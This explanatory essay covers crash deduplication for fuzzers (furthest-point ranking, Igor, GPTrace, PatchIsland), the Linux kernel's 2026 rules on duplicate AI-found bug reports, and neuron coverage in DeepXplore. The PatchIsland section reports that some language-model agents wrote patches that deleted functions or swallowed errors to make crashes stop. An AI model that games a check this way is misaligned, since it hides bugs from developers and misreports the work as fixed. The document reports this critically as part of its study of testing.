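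A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, and a compiler fuzzer tests it on random programs. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) reported that several compiler developers in industry had stopped using the fuzzer Csmith, even though it was still finding bugs, because sorting through each morning's failures was no longer worth the effort.

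Compiler teams can't fix bugs fast enough to keep the number of open ones small. In November 2012, GCC, a widely used C compiler, had 2,403 open bugs of normal or higher severity, and more than half were over two years old. A fuzzer that keeps triggering even some of these will produce so many duplicates that new bugs are hard to find.

Chen and colleagues left the failures ungrouped and sorted them into a reading order, in which each test is the one that differs most from everything above it. If L is the set of tests already listed and d(x, y) is the distance between tests x and y, the next test is the x with the largest value of

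min d(x, y), taken over all y in L.

This rule is called furthest point first. Suppose five failing tests lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 5, D at 9 and E at 11, and the list starts with A. The table gives each remaining test's distance to the nearest test already listed.

| Listed so far | B | C | D | E | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 | E |
| A, E | 1 | 5 | 2 | – | C |
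| A, E, C | 1 | – | 2 | – | D |
| A, E, C, D | 1 | – | – | – | B |

If A and B come from one bug, D and E from another, and C from a third, the first three tests in the list cover all three bugs. A reader going in random order would need 3.8 tests on average, so the gain is small. But if the fuzzer had produced another thousand tests between A and B, the list would still begin A, E, C, D, while random order would take about 587 tests on average.

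Developers can also start the list with tests that trigger bugs they know about and don't want to see again. If they mark A as known, E becomes the first test they read and B the last.

### Measuring the distance between two failures

The ranking is only as good as the distance measure it uses, and nobody knows in advance what will trigger a compiler bug. The trigger may be an unusual sequence of fields in a data structure or a very large number of variables. Chen and colleagues therefore tried several distance measures.

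One was edit distance, the smallest number of characters you must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They divided this number by the length of the longer text and applied the resulting measure to the test programs, to the compiler's output as it crashed, and to reports from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors.

They also described each failure by a list of counts, such as how often each word or symbol appears in the test program, or how often the compiler ran each of its functions or lines. For C programs they added 45 features they suspected of causing trouble, including obvious divisions by zero. They compared two lists v and w by their Euclidean distance, √(Σ(vᵢ − wᵢ)²).

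Common words would dominate these counts, so Chen and colleagues weighted each one by

(count in this test / all words in this test) × log(number of tests / number of tests with the word).

Suppose a word makes up 2 of the 20 words in a test. If it occurs in 10 of 1,000 tests, its weight is 2/20 × log₁₀(1,000/10), or 0.2. If it occurs in 500 of them, its weight is 0.03, and a word that occurs in every test has a weight of 0.

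Before measuring anything, they used an automatic reducer to simplify each test for as long as it still failed. The raw tests were often over 100 kB, and most of that text had nothing to do with the bug. Many tests became identical once reduced.

| Failures | Tests | Left after shrinking | Average size | Gain over random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 2,501 | 704 | 128 bytes | 32 times faster |
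| GCC wrong translations | 1,298 | 1,275 | 243 bytes | 2.6 times faster |
| SpiderMonkey, all failures | 2,603 | 1,749 | 68 bytes | 4.6 times faster |

SpiderMonkey is Firefox's JavaScript engine. The tests triggered 46 bugs in GCC and 28 in SpiderMonkey, and the last column shows how much sooner a developer who follows the ranking finds examples of them. Chen and colleagues tested old versions because developers had since fixed most of the bugs, and those fixes helped establish which bug each test triggered.

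Shrinking alone removed 72% of the GCC crashes but less than 2% of the wrong translations, and the ranking also helped far more with crashes. This is probably because a crashing compiler usually prints a message about what went wrong, while one that translates a program incorrectly prints nothing unusual, so there is less to compare. Wrong answers from a language model are more like wrong translations than crashes.

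### Reading only the first twenty

Sorting failures into 595 groups is little help to a reviewer who has time to examine only twenty, because somebody still has to choose which twenty. With a ranked list, the reviewer can start at the top and stop at any point. Chen and colleagues report that examining a few tens of tests in ranked order reveals many more bugs than examining the same number at random.

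Mistakes also do less harm in a ranking. If the distance wrongly separates two failures with the same cause, the reviewer reads one extra failure. If it wrongly puts two bugs close together, the second moves down the list but stays on it. Chen and colleagues also tried clustering the tests and reading one from each cluster, but furthest point first was faster and more effective in all their case studies.

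The rule ranks a strange-looking test near the top even when the strangeness has nothing to do with its bug. A serious bug whose tests resemble those of a trivial one may end up far below twentieth place. The order also doesn't show how common each bug is. The reviewer can't use the Good-Turing formula to estimate how many bugs remain, because the formula needs a random sample and the rule picks the first twenty tests for their differences.

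### Shrinking the run instead of the input

A coverage-guided fuzzer favours inputs that run new code, so its crashing inputs often run a lot of code unrelated to the crash. Two crashes from the same bug can then look very different. To remove this unrelated code, *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses a fuzzer that alters a crashing input and keeps the versions that still crash but run less code.

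Igor then draws each shortened run as a graph of code blocks and the jumps between them, and clusters the crashes whose graphs are similar. Shortening a run could make it trigger a different bug, so Igor only accepts inputs that run a subset of the original code. Jiang and colleagues found that this produced 90% fewer false positives than AFL's crash exploration mode.

In its own test, Igor sorted 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs into 48 groups. Igor also published a larger collection of crashes, which took 58.7 years of processor time to generate and about 30 working days to label by hand. This collection later became the test set for a rival method.

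### Comparing crash reports by meaning

Edit distance compares spelling, which can mislead. The function names `beginPass` and `beginParse` are two edits apart, but the functions may do unrelated things. *GPTrace* instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.

GPTrace uses three texts for each crash:

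- the list of active function calls, with repeated entries removed;
- the same list without the values passed to each function;
- AddressSanitizer's error report, without its own copy of the call list and its map of memory.

The embedding model, from OpenAI, turns each text into 3,072 numbers. GPTrace keeps the first 64, because the model puts the most important information first and clustering works badly on long lists. It scales the three lists v₁, v₂ and v₃ to the same length and adds them:

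v = v₁/|v₁| + v₂/|v₂| + v₃/|v₃|.

Adding them strengthens any feature that appears in more than one text.

The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions of points separated by sparser ones, so it doesn't need the number of bugs in advance. A cluster can be as small as two crashes, and a crash that fits no cluster forms its own group. The result depends heavily on a distance threshold that controls how finely the algorithm divides dense regions, and GPTrace tries many values. It keeps up to ten groupings whose clusters are dense and well separated, narrows these to the ones that persist over a wide range of distances, and picks the one with the fewest groups.

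That last step favours merging. *GPTrace* argues that extra groups waste people's time, whereas a bug hidden by a merge will probably turn up again after developers fix the other bug in the group. This works for a team that fixes bugs quickly, but less well for the compiler teams with two-year-old bugs.

### Purity, inverse purity and the F-measure

A grouping can split one bug across several groups or merge several bugs into one group, so researchers need at least two scores. Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group. It falls when a method merges bugs. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the group with the most crashes from their bug, and it falls when a method splits bugs.

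Suppose bug X causes 90 crashes and bug Y causes 10. A method puts 60 of X's crashes in one group and the other 30 in a second group with all 10 of Y's. Purity is (60 + 30)/100, or 90%, and inverse purity is (60 + 10)/100, or 70%.

Putting every crash in its own group would give perfect purity, and putting them all in one group would give perfect inverse purity. The F-measure combines the two concerns. For each bug and group, precision P is the share of the group that comes from the bug, recall R is the share of the bug's crashes that are in the group, and

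F = 2PR / (P + R).

Each bug gets the F of its best-matching group. X best matches the first group, where P is 1, R is 0.67 and F is 0.8. Y best matches the second, where P is 0.25, R is 1 and F is 0.4. Weighting each F by its bug's share of the crashes gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 76%.

Because of this weighting, rare bugs barely affect any of the three scores. In the example, a reviewer who reads one crash from each group has a 75% chance of missing Y, even though purity is 90%. The rarest bug in cxxfilt had two crashes out of more than 57,000, so losing it would change purity by about 0.004 percentage points.

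### How the methods compare

GPTrace was tested on the Igor collection, which after some cleaning contained about 325,000 crashes with 50 known causes in 14 programs. The paper compares GPTrace with Igor and with two other methods. Crashwalk hashes the whole list of function calls, and DeFault groups crashes by the blocks of code most closely associated with crashing.

The first four columns below combine or average the results for the 14 programs. The last two give an average per bug, so a rare bug counts as much as a common one.

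| Method | Groups for 50 bugs | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure | Extra groups per bug | Other bugs sharing a group with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% | 94% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% | 76% | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% | 82% | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% | 72% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

At ten minutes per group, a reviewer would need about 12 hours for GPTrace's groups and about 200 for Crashwalk's. GPTrace merges only slightly more bugs than Crashwalk does. A shorter stack hash would probably have produced fewer groups than Crashwalk, so GPTrace may save less time compared with the best possible stack hash.

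The number of groups alone is a poor way to judge these methods. Igor produced 40 groups, close to the correct 50, but the average bug shared a group with 2.5 others. GPTrace produced six groups for the six bugs in tiffcp, a tool for copying TIFF images, but its purity there was only 85% because some crashes were in the wrong groups.

GPTrace did worst on xmllint, a tool for checking XML files, where many runs were long and nearly identical even when the bugs differed. It made 22 groups for eight bugs, with an F-measure of 68%. With two other embedding models, GPTrace put every xmllint crash into a single group, which scored 74% even though it is useless to a developer. One bug causes nearly four-fifths of the xmllint crashes, so a method can score well by keeping that bug's crashes together, even if it doesn't separate the other seven bugs.

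The comparison with other methods calls for caution. The GPTrace team had to write their own version of DeFault because its code was not public. Igor did much worse in this comparison than in its developers' own test. All 14 programs are well known, so text about them was probably in the embedding models' training data, and GPTrace might do worse on a company's private code.

But GPTrace is much easier to run than Igor. Call lists and sanitizer reports are quick to collect, and with a local model GPTrace sorted the whole collection in about 40 minutes. Igor's shortening step alone would have taken almost 4,000 hours of processor time.

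### Grouping crashes by repair

All the methods so far assume that similar crashes have the same cause. Klees and colleagues avoided this assumption in the cxxfilt experiment by checking which fix stopped each crash, but they needed years of fixes that developers had already written. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write the fixes while the fuzzer is still running.

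PatchIsland was built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team's system had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. PatchIsland accepts a patch if the program still compiles, the crash no longer happens and the program still passes its functional tests.

PatchIsland then uses the patches to sort crashes in two phases. When a new crash arrives, PatchIsland tests it on the versions of the program it has already patched. If any patch stops the crash, it counts as a duplicate. Otherwise it joins a queue for repair, and PatchIsland checks the queue again whenever it has a new patch.

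The second phase compares patches with each other, because an early patch may be too narrow. Suppose an image program has a function that copies names without checking their length, and uses it for both PNG and GIF files. The first crash comes from a PNG file, and the first patch adds a length check only to the PNG code. A GIF file with a long name still crashes the program, so PatchIsland writes another patch inside the copying function. It then tests the new patch on the PNG crash. Since the new patch stops that crash too, PatchIsland merges the two patches and treats both crashes as one bug.

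In the contest final, PatchIsland used its patches to identify 65 of 122 crashing inputs as duplicates. Another 17 stayed unsorted because they came from two vulnerabilities it failed to patch. This is a limitation because the bugs that are hardest to fix may also leave the most inputs unsorted.

### Patches that are too broad or hide the symptom

A patch can stop a crash without being a good repair. Deleting a function is the simplest way to stop every crash in it, and Kim and colleagues found that some of their language-model agents quickly produced patches of this kind. If such a patch is accepted, every later bug in that function will look like a duplicate of the first.

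Functional tests should catch this if someone has written them. The contest organisers planted vulnerabilities in the software and prepared accompanying tests. For these vulnerabilities, 27 of PatchIsland's 28 accepted patches were correct. PatchIsland also wrote 14 patches for vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted, where such tests were lacking, and ten were wrong.

One of the wrong patches dealt with a crash in a library for reading JSON, a common data format. PatchIsland wrapped the call to the library in code that caught the error and returned an empty result, but this left the bug in the library. Sorting crashes with a patch like this can merge separate bugs, because the patch would also hide any other bug in the library that causes the same type of error during that call. And if another part of the program calls the library directly, the original bug can still cause a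 crash there and be counted as new.

Wrong patches seem to have done little damage in the contest. They marked three further inputs as duplicates, and Kim and colleagues confirmed by hand that all three were. But three cases are too few to show that wrong patches usually sort crashes correctly.

Even a correct patch can cover more than one bug. In shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, the code that reads JSON had a faulty length check for each of the words `true`, `false` and `null`, which let the program read past the end of its input. PatchIsland had a crash only for `true`, but its patch corrected all three checks. The organisers had counted three vulnerabilities, but someone who defines a bug by its fix would count one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the boundary between one bug and another is extremely subjective.

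The difference hardly matters to a developer, since all three mistakes are gone, but it matters a lot to anyone who compares fuzzers or language models by how many bugs they find.

### Accepting some double counting

A benchmark has to give the same result the same score every time, so scoring with patches written on the spot is risky. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* doesn't use patches for scoring, so its scores don't depend on whether a developer's fix was complete. Its crash signatures, based on error types and function names, can count one bug several times. The benchmark's developers accepted this because they considered it impractical to have people study every crash to find its real cause.

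They limit the effect by counting at most three signatures in each of the 77 challenges. Without this cap, scores would have been 33% higher for Claude Opus 4.8, 31% higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% higher for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus was the best of the three models they tested. The models would have ranked the same without the cap, but the gap between the top two would have been larger.

The cap can itself lead to the wrong amount of credit. Opus produced 11 signatures in one challenge built on FlatBuffers, a library for storing data, but the signatures don't show how many bugs caused them. Credit for three signatures is too much if they all came from one bug, and far too little if they came from 11.

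Signatures can also merge different bugs, and the cap doesn't prevent that. During a run, the benchmark reports to the model whether each crash is new or a duplicate. If the model finds a second bug with the same signature as the first, the benchmark will report a duplicate, and the model may well move on.

### Two bugs that crash in the same place

*FirmReBugger* gives a real example from Gateway, a program that runs on a small embedded device. Gateway has two buffers close together in memory, one for incoming data and one for the state of the device's pins. Each has its own overflow bug, and either overflow can overwrite a function pointer stored beyond both buffers. The overwrite has no visible effect until the program tries to use the pointer. The program then crashes at the same place, whichever buffer overflowed.

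A method that uses only information from the moment of the crash will merge these bugs. AddressSanitizer would normally separate them by stopping the program at the faulty write, but firmware fuzzers usually have to work without sanitizers. Repair could also separate them, since a length check for one buffer would not stop the other from overflowing. But a patch that only checks the pointer before using it would stop both crashes and merge the bugs again.

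FirmReBugger handles such cases with a separate test for each of 313 known bugs. Each test watches a particular point in the program and checks whether the conditions for that bug are present, so it can recognise the bug wherever the program later crashes. A crash that matches none of the tests may be a new bug.

Finding the cause of one bug took between 30 minutes and four hours, and writing the test took about 30 minutes more. This work uncovered a bug in a door lock's firmware that the developers of a fuzzer called Fuzzware had missed, as had evaluations of five other fuzzers on the same firmware. Fuzzware had triggered the bug, but another, easily triggered bug had produced about 1,600 crashes in the same program.

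## The Linux kernel in 2026: many searchers, the same bugs

A team can group crashes by stack hash, embedding or patch only if it has all the crashes. In 2026, Linux kernel developers kept receiving reports of the same bugs because many people were searching the code separately and couldn't see each other's results.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. It has about 40 million lines of code, and each part has its own maintainers, the developers who review changes to it. Someone who finds a vulnerability can write to a private mailing list, where security officers check the report and help the maintainers fix the bug.

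### From a few reports a week to several a day

In March 2026 Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said this list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. That is at least an elevenfold increase. Most of the reports described real bugs.

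A few months earlier, Tarreau (2025), in *insist on the plain-text requirement for security reports*, had objected to AI-generated reports with so many formatting marks that developers couldn't read them in an ordinary email. By spring, the main problem was duplicate reports.

In late April, Tarreau's *Documentation* (2026) proposed new rules for bug reporters. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted to go further and treat every security bug found by AI as public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed. On 8 May Tarreau wrote that the list had received about one duplicate a day in the previous week, and that some bugs had been reported three times. He had also asked a language model running on his own computer to search the kernel's networking code for one class of bug. Without any hint, it found a bug that somebody else had recently published.

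Torvalds announced the new rules on 17 May, along with a test version of Linux 7.1. In his post, quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Developers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

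The share of reports that were duplicates is hard to estimate. One duplicate a day, out of five to ten reports, would be 10–20%, but the two figures come from different months, and Tarreau may not have counted reports of bugs that developers had already fixed.

### Why a private list made it worse

The list is private so that developers can fix a bug before attackers learn about it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, developers may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. They keep the report and their discussion of it confidential forever.

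Suppose Ana finds a bug with a language model on Monday and reports it privately. Ben runs the same model on Tuesday and finds the same bug. He searches the public lists, sees no mention of it and writes his own report. Somebody on the security team then has to read it, recognise it as a duplicate and answer it. If Ana had posted a fix in public, Ben could have found it and skipped the report. Torvalds wrote, in a passage reposted on longform.social, that a private list "only makes that duplication worse".

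Publishing everything wouldn't have stopped all the duplicates, though. Two people who find the same bug within an hour will both report it. And when a reporter sent in a bug that developers had fixed a month earlier, the fix was usually already public and the reporter hadn't checked. According to the documentation, a significant part of all reports are for bugs that have already been fixed, and reporters should test recent versions of the kernel first.

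### What reporters have to do now

Since May, anyone who uses AI to find a kernel bug has had to treat the bug as public. They must not, however, publish the reproducer, which is the code or steps that trigger the bug.

In November Tarreau reorganised the rules in a set of 14 patches, which Torvalds merged for Linux 7.4. Rudra (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, that people who find a bug with AI now post the fix and a description on the public lists, without explaining how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public fix.

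The rules also limit newcomers to a single report until someone confirms that it is in good shape. If a reporter doesn't answer questions within seven days, the report will probably be dropped. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the private list is now only for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, but reporters who are unsure should still write privately.

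Public fixes also get more testing. Several parts of the kernel have automatic tests that run on posted fixes, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko checks them too. A fix sent privately misses these checks at first.

The obvious risk is that an attacker can read a public fix and work out the bug. During the discussion in May, Joshua Peisach objected that immediate disclosure would draw attention to bugs that few people knew about. Tarreau replied that criminals were probably already using these bugs, and that keeping reproducers private would slow down the less skilled attackers, who in his view do the most damage. He was guessing about what criminals had found, based on the fact that researchers kept finding the same bugs.

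### Duplicates, false reports and too many real bugs

Press accounts of the "flood" often mix three burdens, including duplicates and false reports, that call for different remedies. Sharing results reduces duplicates because a searcher can check whether a bug is already known. But it does little against false reports, since each may describe a nonexistent bug that no one has reported before.

Many complaints outside the kernel are about false reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes a GitHub engineer whose team was receiving theoretical attacks that failed on close examination. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each attack. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in April that junk was no longer a problem. There were more reports,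 and the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities was higher than in 2024. Better AI tools, as well as the end of payments, may have contributed.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, most reports to the security team describe real bugs that aren't security problems, and reporters often send them because they have misunderstood what the kernel is supposed to protect against.

Even if every report were correct and unique, developers might have more bugs than they could fix, which Stenberg expected to be the next problem for open-source projects. The best public figures for the kernel are counts of vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) gives about 500 per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0 and over 1,500 for version 7.2. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports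 that kernel developers published 432 CVEs in two days in July.

These numbers don't mean that Linux has become three times as dangerous. Kroah-Hartman confirmed that his graph shows vulnerabilities fixed in each release, not newly introduced ones, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Some of the bugs may have been in the code for years. The kernel project also assigns CVEs readily. Any fix for a weakness that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability can receive one, and TechSpot describes the vast majority as low-priority or confined to obsolete code.

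Duplicates should hardly affect the count, because a bug that ten people report still needs only one fix. But the count leaves out bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so it can't show how far behind the maintainers are. AI can write a fix quickly, but a maintainer still has to decide whether it is right. There are only scattered signs of a backlog. On 1 November the maintainer of the kernel's clock drivers still had several sets of AI-generated fixes to review, according to OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026).

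Later that month Torvalds had better news about BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. BPF had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point.

### Shared tools have shared blind spots

Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Each run of a tool has a 50% chance of finding each of ten bugs, and no chance of finding the other 90. Each searcher runs the tool once, removes duplicates from the results and sends one report per bug.

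With k searchers, the expected number of reports is 5k, and the expected number of different bugs is

10 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ).

The last column of the table shows what would happen if each searcher had a different tool that could find a different set of ten bugs.

| Searchers | Reports | Different bugs, same tool | Duplicates, same tool | Different bugs, different tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
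| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 50 |

The tenth person to use the same tool sends five reports but adds only about 0.01 new bugs on average. Every searcher has already removed all the duplicates from their own results, so better deduplication within each search wouldn't prevent any of the 40 duplicate reports.

Real searches are somewhere between the two extremes. People using the same model can give it different instructions or point it at different files, and different models can find the same bug.

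An audit by OpenAI gives some idea of the overlap. In October the company used AI agents to search the kernel for privilege escalations, bugs that let a user gain powers they shouldn't have. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, the agents wrote 1,169 working exploits. Removing duplicates and false positives left 948 distinct bugs, a 19% reduction.

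That sorting couldn't show which bugs other people already knew about. By the time OpenAI had finished, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948, and about a third were under public discussion. The others may have been new, but public records don't show how many had already been reported privately.

Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that the model in the audit found about five times as many privilege escalations as OpenAI's July model, even though developers had been fixing bugs in the meantime. If most of these escalations were new, AI can find some bugs that nobody else has found yet. A new model, like a new fuzzer, can reach bugs that the old one missed. The size of the search may also matter, since the audit cost about $1.2 million.

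### How parallel fuzzers share their progress

People who run many copies of a fuzzer face the same problem, and AFL has a simple way to reduce it. Each copy has its own queue of seeds, but it also regularly runs seeds from the other copies' queues and keeps any that produce behaviour it hasn't seen before. The copies can be on different machines. According to AFL++, they can also test different programs that read the same file format, which often benefits both.

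Suppose several copies of a fuzzer are looking for the four-byte code LYNX. If one copy finds LYNA, whose first three letters are correct, the others can import it and start from there. Without sharing, each copy would have to find those three letters on its own.

The copies of AFL share their progress toward bugs but not their crashes, because AFL leaves crashing inputs out of the queue. Two copies can therefore each save a crash from the same bug, and somebody has to compare the crash folders afterwards.

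The kernel's rules do roughly the opposite. Searchers publish their finished fixes, so others know what to leave out of their reports, but they don't have to publish where they looked and found nothing. If someone spends a week searching a driver without finding a bug, the next person may spend another week on it with the same model.

Sharing is also easier for fuzzers because one person usually controls all the copies. The kernel's searchers are strangers to one another, and attackers may read their results.

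### What a duplicate is good for

A second report of a bug takes time to read, but it is also evidence that the bug is easy to find. Tarreau argued that even one AI find proves that AI can find the bug, so someone else probably will too. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes another developer who was tempted to stop keeping such bugs secret at all, and lists maintainers of the kernel and of several internet name servers who seemed to agree.

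If three out of ten people who run a tool report the same bug, an attacker who runs that tool has roughly a 30% chance of finding it. If nine out of ten report it, the fix is urgent. Maintainers seldom know how many people have run a tool, but they can count the reports, so it makes sense to merge duplicates into one entry and record how many people found the bug independently, instead of just deleting the extra reports.

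But a bug that many people find may still be harmless. People using language models kept reporting security bugs in vme_user, an old kernel driver. On 27 November Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to remove the driver because it had no users left and the reports were wasting everyone's time, according to OpenNET. Deleting code, as some of PatchIsland's agents did, is a bad way to repair a program that people depend on. But no one depended on vme_user, and removing it eliminated all its bugs and prevented further reports of them.

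## DeepXplore and TensorFuzz: building a coverage signal for neural networks

AFL's coverage record is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. The code has many branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) write in *TensorFuzz* that most of them depend on the size of the matrices (tables of numbers) the network multiplies, and this size doesn't change between inputs.

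*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks and found that, in most of them, a single randomly chosen input ran every line of code.

### What makes code coverage useful

Code coverage has several properties that a substitute should ideally share:

- It is discrete. A program either makes a jump or doesn't, so nobody has to decide how different two runs must be.
- It is cheap. AFL checks its coverage table in microseconds.
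- It never falls when testers add inputs, because a new run can't undo an earlier one.
- It starts low, which leaves plenty of room for discoveries.
- A bug can't cause a failure unless its code runs, so code that no test has reached may hide bugs.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that total coverage shouldn't depend on test order and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

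The link between running code and triggering bugs is the hardest property of code coverage to reproduce for neural networks. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only on the input `0xdeadbeef`. Random tests will almost never hit that number, but a coverage report will at least show that the faulty branch has never run. A neural network can give a wrong answer using neurons that were all active on earlier inputs, with only slightly different values, so a record of which neurons have been active would not show that anything was left untested.

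### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs and t the activation threshold, neuron coverage is

|{n in N : activation of n on x > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

Suppose a network takes two numbers, p and q, and has four neurons. The table shows their activations on two test inputs.

| Neuron | Activation | p = 0.9, q = 0.2 | p = 0.8, q = 0.8 |
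|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, p − q) | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | max(0, q − p) | 0 | 0 |
| C | max(0, p + q − 1) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | max(0, A + C) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first input covers A and D, so neuron coverage is 50%. The second input adds C and raises it to 75%. With a threshold of 0, the first input already covers A, C and D, and the second adds nothing. With a threshold of 0.65, the second input also adds nothing, because C's activation doesn't exceed the threshold. Whether the second input counts as new therefore depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

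Neuron coverage is discrete once the tester has chosen a threshold, and it never falls as more inputs are tested. It uses values the network already calculates, but *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) found that testing tools guided by such measures spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them over 100 times faster.

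Whether neuron coverage starts low depends on the threshold. Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.75. Ten random inputs then covered between 0.3% and 33% of the neurons, depending on the network. Odena and Goodfellow, who describe neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, cite an experiment from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) in which 25 random images brought coverage of a handwritten-digit classifier close to 100%. With coverage that high, a fuzzer would get almost no further guidance, even though most of the network's possible behaviour remained untested.

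Another weakness is that neuron coverage ignores which neurons activate together. To explain why networks need better tests, Pei and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A picture of a clown would activate both, and the network might mistake the clown for a red car. But if the tester has already tried an ordinary face and a red car, both neurons are covered and the clown adds nothing to neuron coverage. AFL records jumps between blocks instead of just the blocks visited to avoid a similar loss of information.

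A neuron below the threshold can still affect the answer, unlike a line of code that doesn't run. In the small network, neuron C has an activation of only 0.1 on the first input, but this still goes into D's sum.

Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images in a network with 268 neurons, of which about 84 were active on a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46. This shows only that activations vary with the digit. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Antidote or Placebo?* that inputs causing errors in language models added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy inputs.

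### Searching for disagreement

Pei and colleagues' tool DeepXplore finds failures by differential testing, which compares the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. If two networks classify an image as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong, so DeepXplore can detect the failure without a human label.

DeepXplore starts with an image on which all the networks agree. It picks one network at random and changes the image so that this network becomes less confident in the original answer while the others stay confident. It also picks a neuron that no test has activated yet and tries to raise its activation. With two networks, it maximises

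F₁(x) − λ₁F₂(x) + λ₂a(x).

F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the original answer, and a is the activation of the chosen neuron. λ₁ sets the weight on lowering the second network's confidence, and λ₂ sets the weight on activating the neuron. With more than two networks, the first term becomes the sum of the probabilities from all the networks that should keep their answer.

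For most image tests, Pei and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1, which weights disagreement between the networks more heavily than neuron activation. Suppose the two networks are 95% and 90% confident that an image shows a car, and the chosen neuron has an activation of 0.1. The score is 0.95 − 0.90 + 0.01, or 0.06. If a change to the image moves the confidences to 80% and 30% and the activation to 0.6, the score rises to 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.06, or 0.56. If the change instead raises only the activation, to 0.9, the score rises to just 0.14.

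DeepXplore finds such changes by calculating the gradient, whereas a software fuzzer would have to use trial and error. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower the score, and by how much. DeepXplore moves all the pixels a small step in the right direction and repeats until the networks disagree. This works because a network's output usually changes gradually with its input, while a program's output can jump at any branch.

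Unrestricted changes could turn the image into noise with no right answer. DeepXplore therefore makes only changes that could plausibly happen, such as brightening or darkening the whole image, covering a small rectangle, or adding black specks like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but can't remove any, so the app keeps working.

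### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. The networks were small by current standards, with between 52 and 94,059 neurons each.

From 2,000 starting inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, averaging about one per second on a laptop. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left when shown a picture of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version.

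These figures count failures rather than the faults that cause them. DeepXplore found a failure from each of the 2,000 starting inputs for every Android network, but those failures could all have the same cause. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more with the same root cause, so they don't consider the number of failures a good measure of test quality.

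Pei and colleagues included neuron coverage in the score to make the failures more varied, and compared results with and without it in three experiments on handwritten digits. Including it raised neuron coverage by only about one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. The failing images differed from their starting images by 7–30% more, which the team took as evidence of greater diversity.

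That evidence is weak. DeepXplore measured diversity by adding up the changes to all the pixels, and in these experiments it could only make images brighter or darker. A larger difference therefore mainly means a stronger change in brightness and doesn't show that the networks failed for more varied reasons.

Pei and colleagues added 100 of the failures to the training data of three digit classifiers, using the networks' majority answer as the label. After further training, accuracy improved by 1–3% more than when they added the same number of random images or adversarial examples.

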